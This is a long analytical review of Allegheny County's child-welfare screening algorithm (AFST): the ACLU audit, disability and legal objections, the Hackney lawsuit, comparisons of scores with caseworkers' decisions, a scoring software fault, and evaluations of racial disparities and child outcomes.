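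The criticism applies less to Allegheny. The county held community meetings, published its methods and commissioned an ethical review before the launch, and its own leaders set the original cut-off for the high-risk default. The reviewers described predictive tools in general as "more accurate than any alternative", and the county made a similar claim in its response. But the tool could be more accurate than unaided screeners with or without juvenile probation records, so these claims do not establish whether the model should include those records.

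### What applies to the version now in use

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still uses the AFST, but its current web page does not give a version number. The latest model the audit describes is V3, which was in use by early 2023.

| Feature | First version | V2.1, which the auditors tested | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score or label per household | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jail and juvenile probation records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
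| Public benefits records | Yes | Some removed | Unclear |
| Behavioural health records | Diagnoses | Any history, or time since last contact | Diagnoses |

The entry for public benefits is unclear because the county told Ho and Burke that it had removed welfare and birth data over time but did not say from which version. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services confirms in its April 2024 review that it was still labelling whole households under the same rules, so the criticism of the household score applied to the tool at least until then. The criticism of criminal justice records also applies to V3, though the auditors do not say which of these variables are permanent in that version.

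The 33 and 20 percent figures, the changes in AUC and the rise of up to three points all come from V2.1. A model with different weights could produce larger or smaller effects, so these results cannot be applied to other versions. The figures also show only what the tool would have recommended. The audit did not test the county's claim that the AFST has narrowed racial gaps in screeners' actual decisions.

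### The concern about parents with disabilities

The change from V2.1 to V3 matters most for disability. V2.1 used three variables from the behavioural health records, none of them a specific diagnosis. V3, like the first version, includes diagnoses of disorders that can count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. It may therefore be harsher on disabled parents than the version the auditors tested, but they did not have the data to measure this.

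*Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (Associated Press, 2023) had reported that the AFST at times used similar variables, including diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that can indicate a disability. The county replied that such data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support. It later told Ho and Burke that it counted the benefit partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect.

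Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, said there was no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates. She objects to rating parents on traits they cannot change when social workers are supposed to look at behaviour.

The county's argument about prediction does not resolve her objection, because the tool predicts removal. A 2012 federal report noted that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody in as many as 80 percent of cases. If agencies and courts took some of those children because of prejudice, a diagnosis would predict removal partly because of that prejudice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this dispute and notes that a variable can be justified for its accuracy and still reflect values that others would contest.

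Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, also raised a legal objection, telling the ABA Journal that the ADA prohibits state and local governments from using screening tools or criteria that point to people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein answered that the tool is "advisory only" and that people make the decision. Human review reduces the score's influence but does not remove it, because a high enough score changes the default decision.

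### The Justice Department and the Hackney case

On 31 January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into the AFST, citing three anonymous sources. Two of them said the lawyers had urged them to file complaints. The county said it had not heard from the department and was "not aware of any concerns" about the variables from past evaluations or community feedback. The ACLU had first asked the county to comment on its audit eight days before the story appeared, though the county may already have written its statement by then.

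In March, Ho and Burke described the federal inquiry as an investigation. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, later told the ABA Journal that the investigation had formally begun in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

HRDAG's account of how the audit relates to this inquiry does not fit the dates. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* says the ACLU became involved when the Justice Department became concerned about the tool, but the county had handed over its data by July 2021, more than a year before the first reported federal interest. HRDAG also wrongly lists race among the factors in the AFST score.

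Frank had filed a complaint with the department on behalf of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, and had filed or helped with two more for families affected by mental illness or addiction. The Hackneys' baby daughter had been refusing her bottle, and in October 2021 they took her to hospital, where doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. According to the couple's lawsuit, as reported in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024), someone told the state hotline on 10 November that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed food. The county took the baby into foster care eight days later.

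According to Frank, a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county's policy is that caseworkers never see the score after screening, so the worker may have learned of it some other way or may have been speaking loosely. The county has refused to discuss the case or disclose any score.

It is also hard to tell how much the score mattered, if there was one. The referral itself mentioned the parents' disabilities, and the lawsuit quotes a nurse who said she would not send the child home because the family "all seem to have disabilities". The county could have discriminated against the Hackneys even if the algorithm had no effect on its decisions.

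The couple sued the county and several of its staff in February 2024. The claims Ward reports, including false testimony and withheld services, concern people's conduct. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reported that the foster parents had adopted the child, but Ward wrote in March that a hearing on permanent custody was still to come in May.

In April 2026 the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the lawsuit. NCCPR (2026) argues that the AFST will in effect be on trial too, unless the parties settle. The group doubted that the Justice Department was still investigating but did not know for certain. No findings from that investigation appear to have been published by late 2026.

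## Comparing the algorithm's recommendations with workers' decisions

The ACLU's audit tested what the AFST would have recommended, but a supervisor makes the decision and often goes against the score. Researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, have compared the algorithm's recommendations with staff decisions. They take referrals that the county has already handled and work out which ones it would have investigated based on the score alone. This puts no family at risk, but the researchers must choose a rule for turning a score into a decision, and they can observe only what happened after the decision that staff actually made.

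### Investigation rates by race

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, when the county used the first version of the tool. They excluded referrals that staff had to investigate regardless of score, and counted each child in each referral once. Under their score-alone rule, the county would investigate every referral scoring 15 or more and close the rest. The county has never had such a rule, but its software labelled scores of 15 and above "high" risk, and some workers told the researchers they read the label as a recommendation to investigate.

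The figures in the original paper are out of date. The corrected rates come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). On 19 April 2022, county staff told the research team that the county used different data for its own analyses. The older files contained errors in children's ID numbers, and the county had a better way of marking families with open cases, whose referrals staff accept automatically. The county sent new files on 27 April, and by 29 April the team had rerun every calculation. The number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

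| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 2016 to 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016 to 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, 2015 to 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

In the new data, the score alone would have produced a racial gap two and a half times as large as the one in workers' decisions. This supports the main finding of the original analysis, in which the gaps were 20 points for the score and 9 for workers. The new data did not show the apparent rise of about 10 points in the overall investigation rate after the tool was introduced. The older files probably still contained many referrals about families with open cases, which would have inflated the workers' rate.

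Cheng and colleagues chose 15 as the cut-off partly because about as many children would then be investigated under the rule as under workers' decisions. This is no longer true in the corrected data, where 59 percent of Black and white children combined would be investigated under the rule, while workers investigated 47 percent. A higher cut-off would bring these percentages closer, but the gap between Black and white children would probably still exceed the 7.1 points in workers' decisions. For example, the "mandatory" label applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

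A comparison is fairer when the number of investigations is equal. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova made such a comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by taking the referrals with the highest scores, up to the number that workers had chosen. They also compared neighbourhoods where at least 20 percent of households live below the poverty line with all other neighbourhoods.

| Share of referrals investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
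|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap is 15 points for the score alone and 9 points for workers with the tool. The gap by neighbourhood poverty is 11 points for the score and 1 point for workers. Workers' decisions were therefore less unequal than the score's recommendations, even with the same number of referrals investigated. The investigation rates in this table are less reliable than the gaps between them. In an earlier paper on nearly the same period, the same three researchers put the share investigated at around 45 percent, both before and after the tool's introduction.

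### What a smaller gap says about workers

Both teams credit workers' discretion with reducing the disparities in the score. But the gap would also shrink if workers departed from the score at random, without recognising which scores were biased. Suppose staff followed the score for 40 percent of children and decided the rest by lottery. The lottery would treat Black and white children alike, so the gap would shrink to 40 percent of 17.9 points, or about 7.2, which is almost exactly the gap in the county's data.

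Fogliato and colleagues found that, among referrals with the same risk score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high for Black children as for white children, after controlling for the allegation, the worker and the month. The difference was about the same before and after the tool was introduced.

Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, saw a similar pattern in the raw figures, but it disappeared once they also controlled for factors such as the children's ages, the number of allegations and errors in the displayed scores. (Hao-Fei Cheng led the study of the score-alone rule.) Neither result suggests that workers made a general allowance for race. More likely, workers gave the score only some weight, and the other factors they considered differed less between Black and white families than the score did.

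GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, asks how an algorithm with more disparate recommendations could cause workers to make less disparate decisions. The algorithm may not have had this effect. The racial gap in their decisions was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so workers may have carried on much as before.

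County officials objected to the comparison. According to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, did not dispute the figures but called the score-alone rule a "hypothetical scenario" far from how the county uses the tool. She said Allegheny would never use the tool alone to make decisions and doubted that any county would allow it.

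Dalton is right that this comparison cannot show how the tool affected families. It shows what workers' overrides prevented, which an agency would need to know before giving workers less freedom to disagree with the tool. To measure the tool's effects, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, as Rittenhouse and colleagues do in work discussed in the next section. But a scenario without overrides is less remote than Dalton suggests, because under the county's default rules, some scores already determine the decision unless someone overrides them.

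It is also unclear how small the gap should be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of it could reflect real differences in need or danger, and their data cannot establish how much of it workers were right to remove.

### Why the accuracy result reversed

In the original analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children, and workers were correct for 46.5 percent. After correction, the figures were 48.4 percent for the score and 50.4 percent for workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer believe that their analyses can show whether the score or the workers are more accurate.

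The measure itself was poor. It counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or referred again within two months, and closing the referral as correct if neither happened. Most children had neither outcome, so closing every referral would have scored best, like the model in the first section that never flagged anyone. Closing them all would have been correct for nearly 80 percent of children, judging by the original paper's figures.

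Any policy that investigates fewer children therefore tends to look more accurate. This may explain the reversal, because the new data lowered the workers' investigation rate by about 10 points but barely changed the rate under the score-alone rule. It probably also explains much of a racial difference in accuracy, which was 13.6 points under that rule and 5.8 points for workers.

The same problem affects a result in the original paper that seems to favour overrides. Workers were more accurate than the rule at every score from 15 to 20. But fewer than half the children at each of those scores had one of the two outcomes, so supervisors could have improved on the rule's accuracy by closing referrals at random.

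Workers' decisions look worse when judged by the outcomes of cases in which they overrode the algorithm. In the original data, supervisors closed the referrals of 21 percent of the children labelled for mandatory investigation. The published rates imply that about 37 percent of the children whose referrals were closed were later removed from their homes or quickly referred again, compared with about 31 percent of those whom the county investigated.

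The overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because the decision itself affects the outcome. If the county closes a referral, a worried teacher may call again a few weeks later, and the closure then counts as an error. If the county investigates, the visit may settle the teacher's concern and prevent a second call, or it may lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. Cheng and colleagues, who recognise this difficulty, had to judge the score's hypothetical decisions by outcomes that followed the workers' real ones.

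As the oracle test showed, even a perfect forecast of removal would not settle whether a family should have been investigated. Workers told the researchers that they were looking for immediate danger, not trying to predict what a court might do within two years. The earlier paper *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) adds that a recent investigation or a staff shortage can also affect the decision. For example, a worker might accept that a family is high-risk but see little use in sending someone to a home that a colleague visited last week.

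### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

For more than two years, the AFST often showed screeners the wrong score. The software queried the county's databases as each referral came in, and some of the queries wrongly returned zeros. As a result, the model could score a parent with several earlier referrals as if they had none. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still read the correct records in the databases.

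De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from correct data. Some differences had an innocent cause, such as a change in who was the alleged perpetrator as the case developed. Fogliato and colleagues give the full distribution for 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017:

| Score on the screen | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
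| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, but even a small error near a cut-off can change a referral's label. The "mandatory" label was missing from 1,958 (69 percent) of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, and it appeared on only 41 referrals that should not have had it.

Cheng and Chouldechova date the end of the fault to February 2019, and the county confirmed to the Associated Press that the fault had lasted more than two years. Cheng and colleagues treat the scores as correct after December 2017, when the data in the 2020 study end, but that date seems too early. If the fault lasted until February 2019, it outlasted the first version of the tool. Results from those years therefore come from a tool that usually failed to give its strongest warning, and a tool that worked correctly might have influenced workers more.

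### Whether workers saw through the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment and found that workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among referrals that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. If they had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right.

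Investigators, who do not see the score, seem to have agreed with these decisions. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This supports the decisions more strongly than a match with the recalculated score alone, although the investigators could read the same family records as the screeners and may have given them similar weight.

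De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers can often recognise a wrong score and override it, but the workers may not have recognised the errors. A worker who never looked at the score, and judged each family by its records and the caller's account, would also have investigated more of the families whose risk the software had underestimated, because the worker would have noticed the danger. The fault also did not affect families at random, as Fogliato and colleagues stress, so the underestimated families may have differed from the others in ways that even the correct score did not capture.

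There is some evidence that workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the referrals that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The label itself can't easily explain the increase, because it was missing from most of these referrals. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and suggest that the tool may have drawn workers' attention to families' histories. The field-screen change that took effect with the tool may also explain the increase, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no policy change at the time.

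The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. In the 2020 study, staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. The lower rate could reflect healthy scepticism, but few referrals were wrongly labelled. If the number was close to the 41 in the follow-up, the 9-point difference would have disappeared if staff had decided four of them differently.

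The follow-up compared these referrals with similar unlabelled ones, and the results suggested the opposite. Staff were more likely to investigate the wrongly labelled referrals, and investigators were less likely to find a reason to open or reopen a case. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. With so few referrals, the difference in investigation rates did not meet their threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02, where they required p < 0.01).

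Workers were fairly good at finding danger that the score had missed, but it is doubtful that they were as good at dismissing false alarms, which matters more for a family that does not need an investigation. Supervisors must also justify in writing any decision to close a high-risk referral, which makes false alarms harder to dismiss.

### Newer workers and the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, because many of the workers had learned to screen referrals before the county began showing them scores. If so, that benefit might fade as those workers left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested the idea with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They sorted 76 screeners into three groups by how many referrals they had handled before and after the county introduced the tool.

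| Group | Definition | Screeners | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | At least 300 referrals before the tool and 300 after | 11 | 41% |
| Junior | Started after the tool, at least 300 referrals | 16 | 34% |
| Temporary | Everyone else | 49 | 25% |

Less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners did. Senior screeners also sent more referrals for investigation at almost every score, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the allegations, the people involved and the supervisor. Higher scores do not explain the difference, because the groups handled referrals with nearly the same average score (13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups). However, supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and the score may not measure that complexity.

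Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners compensated better for the faulty scores. This counts against the idea that screeners protected families from the tool's errors because they had worked for years without it, but with only 11 senior screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

The study does not show which group made better decisions. Newer screeners may have agreed with the score more closely because they used good information more consistently, or because they had less confidence in their own judgement. Senior screeners' higher investigation rate could mean that they noticed more danger or that they investigated more families unnecessarily. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the traits of people who stay in a stressful job. But if newer staff continue to follow the score more closely as they replace senior colleagues,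 the county's decisions will move towards the results of using the score alone, even if no one changes the rules.

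## What happened to children and disparities after the tools were introduced

None of the studies in this section found clear evidence that children became less safe after an agency began using risk scores. Any benefits were small. In Allegheny County, a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues and two county-commissioned evaluations reported better-targeted investigations and, on most measures, smaller racial gaps. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) found no fall in repeat maltreatment across 121 counties. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found small effects on screening in one western county, and the effects faded.

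Unlike the Colorado trials in the next section, these studies did not assign the tool at random, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. Their findings depend heavily on how they made that estimate.

### The first Allegheny evaluation

The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, and in 2016 contracted Stanford University to evaluate the AFST. The county paid for the evaluation, and its Department of Human Services wrote the *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The Stanford team compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool, with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when it could produce a score only if a child in the referral already had a county record.

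The most favourable result is that a larger share of the children the county investigated needed attention once the tool was in use. A child counted as needing attention if the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have prompted them to open more cases. The improvement lasted for white children but shrank over time for Black children.

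The share of referred children whom the county investigated had been falling. When the county introduced the tool, the decline largely stopped, but the share did not rise. The county attributes this change to the tool, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the decline would have continued without it.

Results were slightly worse for children whose referrals the county closed. They were reported again a little more often, and the rise was concentrated among those aged 4 to 6. The county had just stopped requiring a home visit before closing referrals for children of these ages, and it thinks that change is the likely cause. The explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the case that the tool produced the favourable results, because other changes made at the same time could have contributed to them. For example, screeners had begun to recommend decisions, where previously they had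 mainly gathered information for their supervisors.

The county had hoped the tool would make screeners more consistent with one another, but the evaluation found no sign that it did. The test covered only the 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, so it could have detected only a very large change. Seven of them investigated a larger share of referrals than before, and four a smaller share. The county suggests that the screeners' new role may have hidden some improvement. It also points out that staff closed 39 percent of the referrals labeled "mandatory," and a score that staff override that often cannot make decisions much more uniform.

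In its summary, the county also credits the AFST with reducing the racial gap in case openings. The gap shrank mainly because investigators opened more cases for white children, which was an improvement only if those families needed the county's help. The Stanford team, however, found "no large or consistent differences across race/ethnic or age-specific subgroups" in the tool's effects.

### The second evaluation and the pandemic

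Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), again working at Stanford and for the county, evaluated the second version of the tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They compared referrals from late October 2019 to early October 2020 with referrals from the same months before the tool was introduced, and followed each child for 180 days. The two periods are more than three years apart, and over half of the later one fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

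Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for differences between the two groups of children, such as age, risk category and past referrals. After the adjustment, the re-referral rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than before the tool for children whose first referral the county had investigated, and 1.4 points lower for those whose first referral it had closed. The drop may not mean that the children were safer, because the pandemic disrupted schooling, and children who are out of school have fewer adults around who might call the hotline. Schools had made 13 percent of the GPS referrals in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data.

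The county also became more likely to investigate a family again within 180 days if it had investigated the first referral (up 3.8 points), and less likely to investigate the family in that period if it had closed the first referral without investigating (down 2.8 points). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treat this as evidence that the first decision had become more accurate. This reasoning is partly circular because the same tool influenced the later decision. A family with a long record will tend to score high both times, so the second investigation shows only that its score stayed high.

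Their results for CPS referrals support this doubt. The county investigates every CPS referral, so the tool could not have improved the first decision. Yet the chance of a second investigation rose nearly as much after these referrals as after investigated GPS referrals. The county had probably changed how it handled later referrals in general.

Removals within 180 days of an investigated GPS referral fell by a third, but they fell by the same proportion after CPS referrals, so the tool probably caused little of the decline. Among children whose GPS referrals the county had closed, removals fell from 2.5 percent to just under 1 percent. This is mildly reassuring, because the rate should have risen if the tool had led staff to close many dangerous cases. However, the general decline in removals could have hidden a small increase in such closures.

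Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the changes around it brought modest improvements, and say that separating their effects is extremely difficult. In March 2019, for example, the county stopped automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its sixtieth day. After adjustment, the share of investigations that led to an open case then fell by 20 percent for GPS referrals and 18 percent for CPS referrals.

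### Two answers on the racial gap

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince measured the gap between Black and white children before and after the tool was introduced, as did Rittenhouse and colleagues. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the rate was higher for white children.

| Racial gap | Study | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS referrals investigated, unadjusted | Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 |
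| GPS referrals investigated, similar referrals with the same score | Rittenhouse and colleagues | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Children in GPS referrals investigated, unadjusted | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Children in GPS referrals investigated, adjusted | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Removal within 180 days of an investigated GPS referral, unadjusted | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 2.1 | −0.2 |
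| Removal within 180 days of an investigated GPS referral, adjusted | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 1.4 | −0.9 |

In five of the six rows, the gap shrank or slightly reversed. In the sixth, it doubled from 7 to 14 percentage points. The county investigated 49 percent of the Black children in GPS referrals before it introduced the tool and 57 percent in 2019 and 2020, while the rate for white children rose from 42 to 43 percent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report these rates in a table but base their conclusion that the gap narrowed on the adjusted figures.

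The adjusted figures instead compare the chances of an investigation for Black and white children of the same age, with similar histories and the same risk category. Holding the risk category constant leaves out any extra investigations that Black families faced because more of them had high scores.

That omission could matter a lot. Among children under the high-risk rule, the share investigated rose from 51 to 82 percent. In the ACLU's audit, the high-risk label applied to 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. At those rates, a 31-point rise among high-risk families would widen the unadjusted gap in investigation rates between Black and other families by about 4 percentage points, even if staff treated families with the same score identically.

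However, the tool may not have caused all of that rise. Before September 2017, staff usually closed new referrals about families who already had an open case or investigation. From July 2019, they fully investigated most of these referrals. Such families made up 15 percent of the GPS records in the later period, and the change would have widened the gap if these families were more often Black.

Rittenhouse and colleagues left out families with open cases, and their data end in September 2019, before the pandemic, so their unadjusted estimate is the better guide to the effect of the tool itself. It suggests that the tool modestly narrowed the gap in its first three years. The unadjusted rates from the second evaluation better reflect what Black families in the county experienced by 2020, which was more investigations than before, but nobody has worked out how much of that increase came from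 the tool.

### Doubts about the timing

In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates, the gap in investigations fell sharply in 2016 and then grew again, except among high-risk referrals, where the reduction lasted. The sharp fall in 2016 is a little surprising because the county had no tool for the first seven months of that year, and for the next four the tool could score only some referrals. The gap was also smaller than usual from April to June, just before the launch, but this may be chance, since the quarterly figures are noisy and show no steady trend before the tool.

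The gap shrank most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from an original 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that the default to investigate high-risk referrals played an important part. That inference is hard to reconcile with the software fault described in the previous section, which lasted for about 30 of the 38 months they studied after the launch. They write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but Fogliato and colleagues found that, up to December 2017, most displayed scores were wrong and most "mandatory" labels were missing.

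The fault does not bias the estimates directly, because Rittenhouse and colleagues recalculated the scores with the latest model. But because the tool's main instruction so often failed to appear, it is less clear how the tool could have narrowed the gap.

### Abuse referrals as a control group

Investigators do not see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. A smaller racial gap in removals could also have other causes, such as a countywide effort to treat Black families more fairly. To separate the tool's effect from these causes, Rittenhouse and colleagues used CPS referrals as a control group. The county always investigates these referrals, which mostly allege abuse, so the tool should not affect them, although a countywide effort should.

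After the county introduced the tool, the racial gap in removals within three months of a referral fell by about 1.8 percentage points for GPS referrals and about 0.1 points for CPS referrals. The difference between these declines is 1.7 points, about half of the original 3.5-point gap.

This method gives a less precise estimate because the county had deleted its CPS records from before 2015, leaving only 19 months without the tool for comparison. The result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 3.5-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase. A simpler comparison, which uses only GPS referrals and goes back to 2010, shows a more statistically certain reduction of 1.9 points but cannot rule out countywide causes.

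CPS referrals also cannot account for changes that affected only GPS referrals. The screeners' new role and the end of compulsory home visits for many families with young children both took effect with the tool. If either change narrowed the gap, the estimate of the tool's effect would include that narrowing. Nor can CPS referrals serve as a control group for the gap in screening decisions, because screeners make no decisions about them.

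### Missed children and unnecessary investigations

A smaller gap would not be an improvement if the county had achieved it by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families unnecessarily. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for both. They counted a closed referral as a miss if a child entered foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as unnecessary if no child entered foster care in that time or, under another definition, if the investigator substantiated none of the allegations.

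| Per 1,000 GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Every figure improved, and a countywide trend does not easily explain this, because the share of investigations that led to no removal or no substantiated finding rose among CPS referrals. Misses fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool brought more white children at high risk of removal to investigators' attention. If so, part of the removal gap may have closed because the county removed more white children from their homes.

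The table uses removal as a proxy for danger, so its results depend on the decisions of the agency under study. If the county was becoming less willing to remove children, the number of misses would have fallen even without the tool. CPS referrals cannot be used to test this, because the county investigates all of them. The last row is also weak evidence, because the tool's developers had rejected official findings as a measure for GPS referrals.

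Among families with scores of 18 to 20, misses fell, but investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common, a drawback that can't be seen in the averages. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that some of these families may have received useful services. That is possible, but they had no data on whether the children were better off.

They also found that screeners' racial gaps became more alike, which might seem to contradict the first evaluation's finding on consistency. The comparison covers 29 screeners, some of whom may have handled as few as 20 referrals in one of the periods. If a screener investigated half of all referrals regardless of race and handled ten from each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 30 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. Some of the difference between the periods could therefore be noise.

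Two of the three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the result. They built the AFST under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. Foundations and public agencies have also funded their research on algorithms in child protection. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data to check the findings.

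### Scores that arrive during an investigation

Some agencies use a score only after an investigation has begun. The most common tool of this kind, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, estimates the chance that the agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. If the estimate is above 50 percent, the caseworker usually reviews the evidence in depth and a supervisor examines the file independently. Reviewers may also coach the caseworker, so any effect could come from the coaching rather than the score.

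*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (Parker et al., 2022) tested whether the process reduced repeat maltreatment. Eiermann describes the result as null. Haim and Vaithianathan describe it as mixed, with more attention to poorer families in some counties of one state and smaller disparities in others. These descriptions concern different outcomes, and neither includes a finding that the process prevented maltreatment. A later section explains why some agencies, including Illinois's, have since dropped the tool.

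Eiermann, of Duke University, tested such tools more widely, using national child protection records of about a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. Of these counties, 116 used the Eckerd tool. Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after a county adopted its tool with similar children investigated in the same county the year before. Eiermann did not use counties without a tool for comparison, judging that they differed in too many ways.

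The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from about one in five. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, both statistically significant, and by 0.5 points for white children, which was not significant. The differences between the white estimate and the other two are not statistically clear, and the Black-white difference is only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Eiermann still takes the results as a sign that such tools can reduce racial disparities.

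The result for Hispanic children has another problem. Eiermann repeated the analysis as if each county had adopted its tool a year earlier. This should have shown no change, but confirmations for Hispanic children rose by 1.3 points. The later fall of 1.2 points may simply have returned the rate to its earlier level.

Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk. Eiermann estimated the risk independently because the vendors keep their scores private. The result is consistent with the tools directing caseworkers to the children they were built to flag. It also means more intervention for poor families, since children in this group were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance.

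The estimates for the ten risk groups average out to a rise of about 0.3 points, whereas the main analysis found a fall of 0.8. This may be because Eiermann matched the children separately within each group, but the difference suggests that the direction of the overall effect depends on the matching. A second method, which looked for a sudden change around the adoption date, also found a fall.

The tools were supposed to prevent repeat maltreatment, but the chance of another confirmation within 12 months rose by 1.3 percentage points after they were introduced. It rose by the same amount at the false introduction date, so the trend probably began before the tools arrived and can't be attributed to them. Across all the checks, Eiermann found no sign that the tools reduced repeat confirmations. However, closer scrutiny could lead caseworkers to confirm more maltreatment even if less of it took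 place.

### When only morning teams could see the score

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large, unnamed county in the western United States that introduced a screening tool in December 2021. Teams of caseworkers there meet in the morning or afternoon to decide which referrals to investigate. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, only the morning teams could see the tool's score. Stanford Law School paid for part of the study, and Vaithianathan is one of the AFST's developers.

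The natural way to use this accident is to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. The abstract of the January 2026 working paper describes such a design, but according to its limitations section, the researchers could not carry it out because unreliable time stamps prevented them from telling morning and afternoon sessions apart throughout the period. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent. Without earlier figures, there is no way to know whether the teams already differed before the launch.

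In the statistical model with the most controls, teams using the tool were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate low-risk and medium-risk referrals. The reduction was only about 2 percentage points for very low-risk referrals, where a useful score should arguably have had the most effect. Haim and Vaithianathan found no increase in investigations of higher-risk referrals. The effects weakened over time even though teams seemed to consult the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that screeners had either learned from the score or begun to ignore it.

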